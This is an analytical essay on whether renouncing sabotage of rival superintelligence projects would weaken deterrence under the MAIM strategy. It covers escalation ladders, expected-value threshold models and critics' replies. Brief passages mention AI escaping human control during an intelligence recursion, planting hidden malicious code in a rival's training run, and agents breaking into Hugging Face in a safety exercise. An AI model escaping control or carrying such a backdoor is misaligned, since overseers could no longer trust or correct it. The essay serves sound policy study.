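# Would renouncing sabotage of rival AI projects remove a check on reckless racing?

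## What would a state give up by renouncing sabotage, and why is that disputed?

A non-sabotage pledge is a state's declared promise not to sabotage its rivals' artificial intelligence (AI) projects, which means not deliberately disrupting or destroying them by covert action, cyberattack or armed strike. The idea comes from a debate about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. No state is publicly known to have built such a system, but some strategists expect the great powers to compete for it and to consider sabotaging each other's attempts.

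Strategists disagree about how the possibility of sabotage affects the AI race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that the threat of sabotage already deters states from bidding for AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared. If they are right, a state that promises never to sabotage gives up a way to restrain its rivals. Others think that fear of attack makes states hurry, in which case the same promise could slow the race.

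### Two states, one of them ahead

Suppose that, of two rival nuclear-armed states, one (the leader) is about a year ahead of the other (the follower), and neither government is sure what the other plans to do. The United States and China are in a fairly similar position. After a summit with China's president Xi Jinping in September 2026, Donald Trump put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and said the United States would not slow down, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

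The leader can keep its present pace or make a dash, accepting higher risk to try to reach superintelligence before the follower can respond. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about a dash through an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out fully autonomous AI research and build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if the whole effort ran only ten times faster than today's, they note, a decade of progress would fit into a year. In the running case, a follower that kept to the old pace would be ten years behind at the end of that year instead of one.

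The leader might win a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals, even nuclear-armed ones, could no longer resist. Hendrycks and colleagues call much the same thing a "strategic monopoly". Their examples include sensors that reveal the position of every nuclear submarine and a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. They distinguish this from "subnuclear dominance", in which the leader can coerce others but nuclear deterrence still holds. All of this is speculative, but even a modest chance of ending up defenceless may be enough to make the follower's government consider acting first.

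The dispute is about more than which state wins, because the leader's rush could also end badly for everyone. Reckless racing is competition in which states cut safety precautions to stay ahead or catch up, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect that humans would probably lose control of a recursion run at full speed. They suspect that officials might still accept a double-digit percentage risk of that outcome if the alternative was to fall behind. For contrast, they cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who set three in a million as the acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues are making judgments about a technology nobody has built yet, and no experiment supports their percentages.

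The follower can spy, hurry, bargain or attack. An attack is preventive if it aims to stop a future shift of power, and preemptive if the follower believes the leader is about to strike. Hitting a data centre just before a recursion starts would usually be preventive, however urgent it felt, because the follower fears a change in the balance of power rather than an imminent strike. The follower might also draw a red line by stating or implying that a certain act would provoke a response, and starting a recursion is an obvious candidate.

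A red line's usefulness depends on how accurately and how early the follower can tell what a rival's AI project is doing. Buildings are easy to see. The Federation of American Scientists mapped the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates from freely available satellite images, according to an essay in Persuasion calling for a global moratorium on superintelligence. The work inside is harder to see, and according to the same essay, better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

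### What the promise would cover

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly hostile acts against an AI project, which is useful for marking where a pledge against sabotage would begin. The lowest rung is espionage, which includes reading developers' messages, hacking their phones and watching their facilities. The next is covert attacks that spoil a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or make chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them come after that, followed by armed strikes on the same targets. The top rung is wider conflict, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

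A non-sabotage pledge would rule out attacks on AI projects, from covert disruption to armed strikes. It would still allow spying and, unless its text said otherwise, threats to retaliate elsewhere, for example against the leading state's trade or its forces abroad.

Theft of model weights, the numbers that encode what a trained model has learned, is hard to classify as either spying or sabotage. The ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* puts it above the threshold of covert sabotage. But only copying the weights leaves the project running, so under the definition used here the theft counts as spying, even though it might wipe out the leader's advantage overnight. In practice, a hacker who has broken into a laboratory's network to read its files may also be well placed to corrupt them later. The laboratory's owners cannot easily tell which the intruder intends, so a follower that kept its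 promise could still appear to be preparing to break it.

The definition also covers only deliberate acts. VOA recounts a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If agents like these accidentally damaged a foreign laboratory, no state would have broken a pledge, though the victim might doubt that it was an accident.

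The drafters of a pledge would also have to decide whether it binds states already at war. Russia has recently struck data centres in Kyiv, and Ukrainian drones have hit several in Russia, according to Báo Mới's *Cố vấn LHQ*, a Vietnamese report that relays an interview by Euronews. Kyiv said that some of its targets earned money for Moscow's campaign. Neither side was trying to stop a superintelligence, so the strikes are weak evidence about preventive attack, but they make it hard to treat an armed strike on a data centre as purely theoretical. Mehdi Paryavi, the United Nations adviser whom Euronews interviewed, reckons that one such centre can cost up to $25 billion and take about three years to build. He suggests putting them underground or behind missile defences. Both are forms of hardening, which means protecting an AI project against attack, for example by burying, dispersing or securing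 it.

A state that signed a non-sabotage pledge could still tighten its export controls, which can also slow a rival down. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. The pledge also wouldn't limit a state's own AI project, so the state could subsidise its laboratories, hire away the other side's researchers and build as fast as it liked.

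That last feature separates the pledge from a moratorium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by independent researchers, would have a coalition led by the United States and China cap the scale of AI training and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, with inspectors tracking the chips. The leader would have to give up a dash for superintelligence under such a treaty, whereas a non-sabotage pledge alone would leave it that option while the follower gave up one means of stopping it.

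### Who promises, and who is freed

A pledge to renounce sabotage is unilateral if one state makes it and mutual if its rivals do the same. The difference matters because a pledge loosens the restraint on the state that receives it. If only the leader renounces sabotage, the follower can work on catching up without fear of attack, while the leader's temptation to dash is unchanged. If only the follower does, the leader has one less threat to worry about. Anyone who believes that the threat of sabotage stops the leader from dashing should therefore be far more concerned about the follower's pledge than the leader's. A mutual pledge has both effects, though they may differ in size.

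Two states can also promise the same thing without trading promises. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes the statement as brief and non-binding. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, add that neither government made its own restraint depend on the other's. Each thought the policy sensible anyway, and they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend this as a model for any understandings from the present talks. It suits nuclear command rather well, since a state that keeps humans in charge is safer whatever its rival does. Renouncing sabotage is harder, because a follower that expects a dash has a selfish reason to keep the option and would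 probably want something in return for giving it up.

Mutual promises to renounce sabotage would be hard to verify. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the think tank R Street, opposes signing any agreement with Beijing and argues that when nobody can detect violations, an agreement constrains the party that honours it and gives the party that cheats an advantage. That argument concerns limits on AI research, but it also applies to sabotage, because training runs are unpredictable even without interference and a sabotaged run can be mistaken for bad luck.

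### The two positions

The first position is that the threat of sabotage deters states from dashing for AI dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance must expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. This is mainly deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation, plays a smaller part through the threats against other assets at the top of the ladder. On this view, the leader in the running case holds back because a dash would probably end in a wrecked data centre, and a follower that renounces sabotage removes that reason.

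The second position is that fear of attack speeds up the race. It rests on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. The leader, afraid of sabotage, hides and hardens its project. The follower can then see and reach less of it, so it assumes the worst and speeds up or prepares to strike early. The leader takes those preparations as proof that it was right to hide. Both end up with less time for safety work than if neither had feared an attack. Mutual promises not to attack, if each side believed them, would remove the fear that starts this cycle.

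The two sides partly agree. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state could misread an act of sabotage and escalate needlessly, and that rumours of hardening could alarm a rival. They think clear thresholds, inspections and understandings not to fortify can control those dangers. Both sides can therefore accept that the threat of sabotage restrains states and also frightens them. They disagree about which effect is larger, which is at least partly a question of fact.

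### No government appears to have offered one

A limited search of news reports and official texts up to 4 December 2026 found no government that had made or formally proposed a pledge not to sabotage rival AI projects, though a secret understanding would not appear in these sources. The debate is therefore about a hypothetical pledge. States have made similar pledges about other technologies. In 1988, for example, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations.

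Governments have agreed on less about AI. At their September 2026 summit, the United States and China agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and the experts who spoke to VOA expected it to be used to report accidents and dangerous failures. The leaders of China, Russia and the United States issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). Its four points deal with United Nations reform, petroleum supply, international courts and nuclear risk, and none of them covers AI.

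The nearest thing to a pledge came a day later, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne. That understanding governs how each state runs its own forces, so it would still allow a general to order a missile strike on a rival's data centre. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

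Paul Triolo, an analyst outside government, has suggested that the two countries define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft, which would partly overlap with renouncing sabotage. MacCarthy and Schonander think the countries can't agree even to this in the next phase of talks.

### What would settle the dispute

There is no actual pledge to observe, so the argument depends on three questions. The first is whether the threat of sabotage restrains anyone now. If the leading state would hold back for other reasons, or would race ahead regardless, then renouncing sabotage removes no check. Trump's remarks in September are slight evidence that the threat does not restrain the United States. He gave the size of the lead as his reason for not opening up American AI to China, and the remarks CBS News quoted did not mention Chinese sabotage. But a president who did fear sabotage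 would be unlikely to say so publicly.

Another dispute is whether fear of sabotage does harm by making states conceal their AI projects, harden them against attack and rush them more than they otherwise would. States also have many other motives for doing all three, including commercial ones, and a pledge would affect only what they do out of fear of attack.

The third question, what each side can see, affects the answers to the other two. A follower that can watch the leader closely can limit its threat to a real dash, but one that sees almost nothing may attack a harmless project or miss a real dash. The leader has to plan for both mistakes.

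## How could the threat of sabotage restrain a dash for superintelligence?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for MAIM on the grounds that a dash for superintelligence would threaten rival states however it ended, and that those states could disrupt it because large AI projects are easy to damage.

### Why rivals would want to stop it

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarizes the strategy and describes two ways that a state building superintelligence could threaten its rivals. If the state keeps control of the system, it could use it to undermine their security, and if it loses control, every state is in danger. The follower therefore has a reason to intervene whether or not it expects the leader to keep control.

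Promises of good behaviour would probably not reassure a rival state. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a Center for AI Safety reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that Russia would take comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence was for peaceful use only. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed that accompanied the strategy's release, argues that Washington might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres if Beijing were on the verge of an intelligence recursion. Washington should therefore expect Xi or Putin to reason the same way about an American project, according to the op-ed.

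The dilemma leaves out a milder outcome, in which the leader keeps control and gains only a modest advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure other countries about its AI programme, notes that a decisive strategic advantage would be technically demanding, because the leader would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a level it could bear. But it also accepts that foreign governments may fear that their countries won't survive, an outcome it calls "trampling", and that this fear may tempt them into preventive conflict. So the argument can hold even with some doubt about what superintelligence would deliver. However, a follower that thought a decisive advantage very unlikely would have much less reason to accept the risks of attacking.

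Not every dangerous capability would provoke sabotage. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that AI with expert knowledge of virology would mostly help terrorists, which gives the great powers a reason to cooperate. He expected sabotage instead over capabilities that upset the nuclear balance.

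### Why a dash would be exposed

States must be able to stop a dash as well as want to, so the argument also depends on how vulnerable AI projects are. Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. They describe security at most laboratories as lax and think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

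The leader could try to close these gaps, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to take considerable time and effort and slow the leader down. A secret project would be no easier. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that satellites would spot a giant data centre in the desert and that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. These judgments are plausible for AI as it was in 2025, when companies built most of the infrastructure in the open, but they apply less well to a government that had several years to prepare.

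If the leader accepts all this, it holds back, and so does the follower, whose own projects are just as exposed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the result as a reciprocal slowdown. In an ordinary race, each side tries to speed up and slow its rival, whereas under mutual deterrence both slow down. Hendrycks suggested that the great powers could still compete in robotics, chips and drones without threatening anyone's survival.

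The threat of sabotage can work without an actual attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors say in the strategy that they are not advocating attacks, and in the interview Hendrycks spoke of a "conditional threat of sabotage". Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, nevertheless reads the strategy as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop their rivals. Both readings have some basis. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which compares possible futures for AI governance, describes a "Threat of Sabotage" regime that could involve repeated attacks or could rest on the threat alone, with states policing themselves to avoid provoking anyone. Only the second version is deterrence in the full sense, because states need to attack only when the threat has failed.

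It is less clear whether this restraint exists yet. The original strategy says that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, while the TIME op-ed predicts that it will become the default as nations wake up to the possibility. In the interview that same month, Hendrycks said he was describing where the world might be later and did not think the idea was on China's radar. These statements can be reconciled if AI projects were already vulnerable to sabotage in 2025 but leaders did not yet realize it. This matters for a pledge because the threat of sabotage cannot restrain a leader who has never considered it.

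### Why retaliation and attribution matter less than in nuclear deterrence

The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. Mutual assured destruction deters a first strike because the victim's surviving weapons would destroy the attacker in return. Under MAIM, rivals act before the project succeeds, so they don't need weapons that can survive a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja call this "preemption", although it is mostly prevention.

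MAIM relies mainly on denial, since disabling an AI project takes away what the leader wanted. *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that strategists often consider denial more stable than punishment, provided it is credible. The analysis comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that favours stopping the development of superintelligence.

This is also why Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, meaning the ability to identify an attacker. A state has to know whom to hit if it threatens revenge, but the threat of sabotage can deter a dash as long as the leader believes that someone will probably ruin it. The leader would lose the project whether or not it learned who was responsible.

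The authors have not always put it this way. The TIME op-ed says that the United States must make clear that destabilising projects "will provoke retaliation", and the conclusion of the original strategy also refers to a retaliatory response. Perhaps they meant only a response to the dash itself. But if sabotage is also meant as a warning, the leader must at least recognise it as sabotage, and probably has to know which government was responsible. An anonymous attack that looks like a software fault might delay a project without deterring anyone.

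### How likely must sabotage be?

A simple model shows how strong the threat would have to be. Its numbers are purely illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

Let *G* be what the leader gains from a dash if nobody disrupts it, and *L* what it loses if rivals sabotage the dash successfully. Both are measured against holding back, which therefore counts as zero. Let *p* be the leader's estimate of the chance of successful sabotage. The expected value of a dash is then

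(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

The leader does at least as well by holding back when this is zero or less, which happens when

*p* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *L*)

With *G* = 10 and *L* = 5, the threshold is 10/15, or about 0.67. A leader who puts the chance of successful sabotage at 70% holds back, and one who puts it at 60% makes the dash.

That standard is hard to meet, because the rival has to notice the dash in time, decide to attack, and then carry out an attack that works. If the leader thinks each step has a 90% chance once the previous ones have happened, the combined chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which is barely above the threshold.

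A non-sabotage pledge mainly affects the rival's decision to attack. The table shows what it would do in three cases, all with a threshold of 0.67.

| Case | Rival notices in time | Rival decides to attack (before → after pledge) | Attack works | Chance of successful sabotage (before → after) | Effect of the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong threat, believed pledge | 0.9 | 0.9 → 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.73 → 0.32 | Removes the check |
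| Strong threat, doubted pledge | 0.9 | 0.9 → 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.73 → 0.69 | Leader still holds back |
| Weak threat, believed pledge | 0.9 | 0.9 → 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.41 → 0.18 | No check to remove |

A pledge removes a check on the decision to dash only if it lowers the chance of successful sabotage from above the threshold to below it. In the bottom row, the pledge cuts that chance by more than half, but the leader would dash with or without it.

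The threshold also depends on the size of the loss, *L*. If sabotage only wastes some money, so that *L* is 1, the threshold rises to 0.91 and denial has to be almost certain. If rivals also threaten assets unrelated to AI, and *L* rises to 20, the threshold falls to 0.33. The punishment at the top of the escalation ladder could therefore help, though at a greater risk of war. MIRI suspects that MAIM would need such threats because sabotage is likely to delay a project rather than stop it.

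The threshold also depends on what the leader expects from holding back. Suppose it could still win valuable contests in robotics or chips, as Hendrycks proposes, making restraint 2 points better. A successful dash is then worth only 8 points more than restraint and a sabotaged one 7 less, which lowers the threshold to 8/15, or 0.53. If the leader instead fears that the follower will overtake it, making restraint 2 points worse, the threshold rises to 12/15, or 0.8. A pledge by the leader alone could therefore make waiting look more dangerous to the leader, because it would free the follower to dash.

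Fear of an AI catastrophe may not be enough to restrain the leader without a threat from rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a formal model of a race to build human-level AI in which a player who waits does nothing to reduce the chance of a global disaster. The smallest prize that would tempt a player to deploy its system is therefore the same however severe the disaster would be.

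The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage if it fails, and *I* a cost that the attacker pays either way. A first strike becomes worthwhile only when the prize reaches

(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π

If *D* is 100, *I* is 2 and π is one half, the prize has to be worth 104 for an attack to be worthwhile. If π falls to one quarter, it has to be worth 308. Greater destruction and a more reliable second strike both make attack less attractive. When *I* is zero, this condition is the same as the sabotage threshold, with 1 − π in place of *p*.

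*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds no credible second strike in the AI race, and so none of the restraint that one would provide. MAIM can be read as an attempt to supply that restraint by other means. Rivals cannot reliably punish a state that already has superintelligence, but they may be able to stop it from getting there. If so, the threat of sabotage provides a restraint that shared fear of disaster does not, and renouncing that threat would be a loss.

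The model simplifies real decisions. MIRI points out that leaders often dislike risk, so some would hold back even when the expected value favoured a dash, while others might gamble out of fear or ambition. Dashes also vary in speed and danger. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a state determined to race would have to spend resources on protecting its project, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. A threat too weak to prevent a dash could therefore still make it slower or less dangerous, and a pledge not to sabotage would then give up a benefit that the model's threshold does not capture.

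### Keeping the threat limited to a dash

The calculation assumes that rivals will leave a restrained leader alone. If they were likely to attack whatever it did, restraint would not protect it, and the threat would give it no reason to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose several measures to limit sabotage to real bids for dominance and keep it from escalating into war.

One proposal is to make sure that both sides understand the escalation ladder, and that rivals climb it only if the project continues. MIRI says this gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker demonstrate its resolve in stages. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if a state responds to early warnings by fortifying its project and refusing to talk, its rivals learn something about its intentions.

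The ladder needs a red line, and they prefer to draw it at an intelligence recursion, which they distinguish from today's use of AI to assist human researchers. Going by most projections, they expect a recursion to take months to years to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks it could take days or weeks.

The question has become more pressing since that exchange. In the lectures introduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research. If that transition is gradual, there might be no obvious day when the line was crossed.

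Hendrycks and Khoja do not think the red line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But Hendrycks told Frazier that China would expect the United States to do the same in return, and that the two economies depend on each other. Those are reasons to fear punishment, so the example shows little about whether vague red lines work for MAIM, where the threat is denial.

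They also want large data centres to be far from cities. Hendrycks compared this with city avoidance in nuclear strategy, under which the superpowers came to aim their weapons at military bases instead of populations. If a data centre shares its power plant with a city, an attack on the plant hurts civilians and invites a much angrier response. A remote site with its own power supply gives an attacker a narrower target. It may also make the threat of sabotage more believable, because a government might hesitate to black out a city but not a lone computing facility.

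The remaining proposals concern transparency. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections of data centres and "location verification", which would check where advanced chips are. The strategy calls for understandings not to fortify, and Hendrycks went further in the interview. He said that security good enough to keep out a superpower would take years, damage competitiveness and probably reduce stability. He cited the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed mutual inspection from the air, as a case where states gained stability by giving up some secrecy.

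This is hard to reconcile with another part of the same strategy. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter says that developers must guard model weights like classified intelligence, so that terrorists and other rogue actors cannot obtain them. A laboratory would have to be secure enough to stop a criminal gang but open enough for a hostile great power to watch its work and, if necessary, disable it. That may be possible, since great powers have far greater resources, but it would be difficult to achieve.

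According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a stable regime would require every side to have both sufficient visibility into rival projects and the capability to sabotage them. If only the leader had that capability, the threat of sabotage would deter only the follower. Visibility may be the harder requirement to meet, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues.

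### The threat as bargaining leverage

Hendrycks and Khoja also see deterrence as an "organic pathway toward cooperation" that could end in verified agreements between states. On this view, the threat of sabotage is useful even if both governments would prefer a treaty, because it helps them reach one and then enforce it. A pledge to renounce sabotage could therefore make a treaty harder to reach and enforce.

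The leader has little reason at first to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, since they might learn valuable secrets. But if it fears that a nervous rival will attack, it can use inspections to show that it has not started a recursion. The follower gains too, because it no longer has to guess what the leader is doing from stolen messages and satellite pictures. Once inspectors are in place, the two sides can agree on earlier and more detailed limits than they could monitor by spying. If one side later breaks the agreement, the other can still disable its project.

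A state that renounced sabotage unconditionally would have less leverage to press a reluctant rival to accept inspections, and no direct means of stopping a violation that inspectors found. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary states would accept a voluntary halt without a robust way to detect and prevent violations. A purely diplomatic agreement might therefore collapse when it was needed.

MIRI objects that the first step is circular. Monitoring the red line requires inspections, but the threat may be too weak to win those inspections while nobody can monitor the line. Spying might provide enough information at first, but Hendrycks and Khoja cite no case where a threat of sabotage has produced an AI inspection agreement, so the pathway is still a conjecture.

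Even if the threat of sabotage does give a state leverage, that is most clearly a reason not to renounce sabotage without getting something in return. A government could use the leverage to obtain inspections by offering to renounce sabotage in exchange. Or it could make its promise lapse if inspectors found recursive self-improvement under way, which would keep the threat in reserve for the kind of project it was supposed to deter.

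## Is the threat strong enough for its removal to matter?

Renouncing sabotage would remove a check on reckless racing only if the threat of sabotage restrains it now, and several analysts doubt that it does. They accept that a state might want to stop a rival's superintelligence project, but they question whether it would risk an attack and whether an attack would achieve enough to deter the rival.

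### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The broadest criticism is *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and argue that AI lacks or may lack them. The table pairs each contrast with a possible reply.

| Nuclear deterrence | Contrast with AI | Possible reply |
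|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line | AI improves gradually, so it is unclear which step is too much | The start of an intelligence recursion could serve as the line |
| States can see missiles coming in time to react | Developers might hide a project, and outsiders may misjudge one they can see | Large data centres are still hard to hide |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods | Anonymous sabotage can still ruin a dash |
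| The victim's weapons survive a first strike | Nobody knows whether a state could hit back after an AI-enabled attack | Saboteurs act before the project succeeds |
| Retaliation almost certainly works | Owners can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere | A delay may be enough to matter |
| Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves | Advanced AI might escape human control | That danger gives rivals another reason to intervene |
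| Both sides understand the situation | Governments do not yet think in these terms | Attitudes can change as officials learn more |

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that attribution and surviving weapons matter less for MAIM because it does not rely on retaliation. The danger of losing control hardly counts against the threat, because it would alarm even the leader's allies. The remaining contrasts weaken the threat more, because a rival still has to recognise a dash and stop it, and the leader has to expect the rival to do so.

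Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that many complaints about MAIM are really complaints about the race to superintelligence, because poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make states nervous even if no one had proposed MAIM. This is a fair defence of their proposals, but it doesn't make the threat of sabotage more reliable. If a leader in the race expects its rivals not to notice a sudden push for superintelligence, it has little to fear from them, whatever keeps them from noticing.

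### Would a rival dare to attack?

The leader can threaten the saboteur in return, which may be the most serious problem for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the US Nuclear Posture Review of 2018, in which the first Trump administration declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. The Chinese government would have to consider this before hacking an American AI project, and especially before firing a missile at one. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that it might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

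To illustrate that choice with invented numbers, suppose China's leaders think domination and nuclear war would be equally bad. They put the chance that an American dash ends in domination at 40%, and they expect sabotage to prevent this half the time. Sabotage then lowers the chance of domination by 20 percentage points, so it makes sense only if it adds less than 20 points to the risk of nuclear war. If they expect sabotage to work just one time in ten, the limit falls to 4 points.

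The United States could make the choice harder still. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy of committing in advance to massive retaliation, hardening US AI projects and concealing their progress. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without well-coordinated red lines. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a gentler approach of deterring conflict by making the American AI ecosystem more resilient. If either policy succeeded, the threat of sabotage would weaken whether or not China renounced it.

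In the RAND paper *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr call threatening to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that the threat is self-defence. They expect governments to find it easier to justify as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. This argument might help a follower win over its public and its allies, but it would not make retaliation less likely unless the leader also accepted it.

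Their own example of the American power grid can be used against them. If fear of nuclear retaliation has protected the grid from cyberattack, it should also help to protect the data centres that depend on it. The example therefore supports Wildeford and Delaney at least as well.

A follower that expected to lose everything might attack anyway, so it matters a great deal what advanced AI could do to a nuclear power. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The rival could use decoys, disconnect critical systems from outside networks and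 find other ways to deliver its weapons, and the attacker could never test its plan in the real world.

If Fearon is right, the follower keeps its nuclear deterrent and has less reason to risk war over a data centre. Superintelligence might overcome defences that AGI could not, but nobody can show this in advance. Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about the technology. A government that feared a disarming strike could launch a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

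The follower could also choose a method less likely to start a war. Delaney ranks five kinds of attack, which he thinks become steeply less likely in this order: cyberattacks, hiring criminals to cut cables, assassinating researchers, missile strikes, and nuclear explosions that would disable electronics across a continent. States already carry out cyberattacks on one another, whereas a missile strike on a rival's civilian AI project would break with current norms. But a leader can probably recover most easily from the methods a follower is most willing to use.

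### Would sabotage cost the leader enough?

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's analysis of the strategy, doubts that saboteurs could do more than slow a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may quickly notice a corrupted run, and they can restart from the last version they trust. Malware that destroys hardware is also limited. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm built to wreck centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. An AI company may use chips of several designs, in several places and under different operators, and staff could switch off the power before the damage spread.

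Delaney describes a form of sabotage whose damage is harder to repair. China might insert hidden malicious code into an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. The United States would still have its model but might not dare to use it for military planning. Either tactic could spoil a bid for dominance without destroying any chips, though the bluff would work only if American engineers could not check the model thoroughly.

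Abecassis also reports on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players act out an AI race. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both projects. In the games he had seen, even unrestricted cyberwarfare and armed strikes never halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and players do not face real attacks. The exercises are therefore limited evidence that states would use covert sabotage but that the prospect of it would not stop either side from racing. If so, a pledge not to sabotage would remove something that slows both projects, but it would not remove a deterrent to racing.

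Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr make a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A threatened state loses its AI programme whether it halts development to avoid sabotage or its rivals sabotage the programme, so it may feel that it has nothing to lose by carrying on.

The earlier model set the threshold for deterrence at *G* / (*G* + *L*), where *G* is the leader's gain from a successful dash and *L* its loss from a sabotaged one, compared with holding back. If the leader loses its programme either way, *L* is zero, and the threshold becomes

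*G* / (*G* + 0) = 1

Sabotage would deter such a leader only if it were certain. With *G* = 10 and a 90% chance of sabotage, a dash is still worth (1 − 0.9) × 10 = 1, compared with zero for holding back. A pledge that cut the chance of sabotage to 40% would raise the value of a dash to 6, but the leader would have made the dash even without the pledge.

The threat can be weaker still if sabotage only delays a project. In the example with *G* = 10 and *L* = 5, the leader gets nothing from a sabotaged project. If it can repair the project and still make gains worth 2, its net loss falls to 3, and the chance of sabotage needed to deter it rises from 0.67 to 0.77. If the delayed gains are worth 6, the leader comes out ahead even after an attack, so no chance of sabotage is high enough to deter it. This case illustrates Abecassis's worry, since he expects states to see the prize as permanent security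 and the alternative as subjugation.

However, the objection that the leader has nothing to lose assumes that restraint means giving up all AI development. Under MAIM, the leader would mainly have to give up fully autonomous AI research. It could still sell AI products and use AI to help human scientists. If that ordinary work is worth 5 and a strike on its data centres would destroy it, *L* is 5 again and the threshold returns to 0.67. The objection is strongest when sabotage spoils only one training run.

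Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that a threat too weak to stop a dash can still make it slower or less dangerous. For example, a leader might keep human researchers closely involved because starting a recursion could provoke an attack. This would slow the leader down and probably make it less likely to lose control. If the follower renounced sabotage, the leader would lose that reason for caution, even though it was already racing.

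### Could anyone say when to attack?

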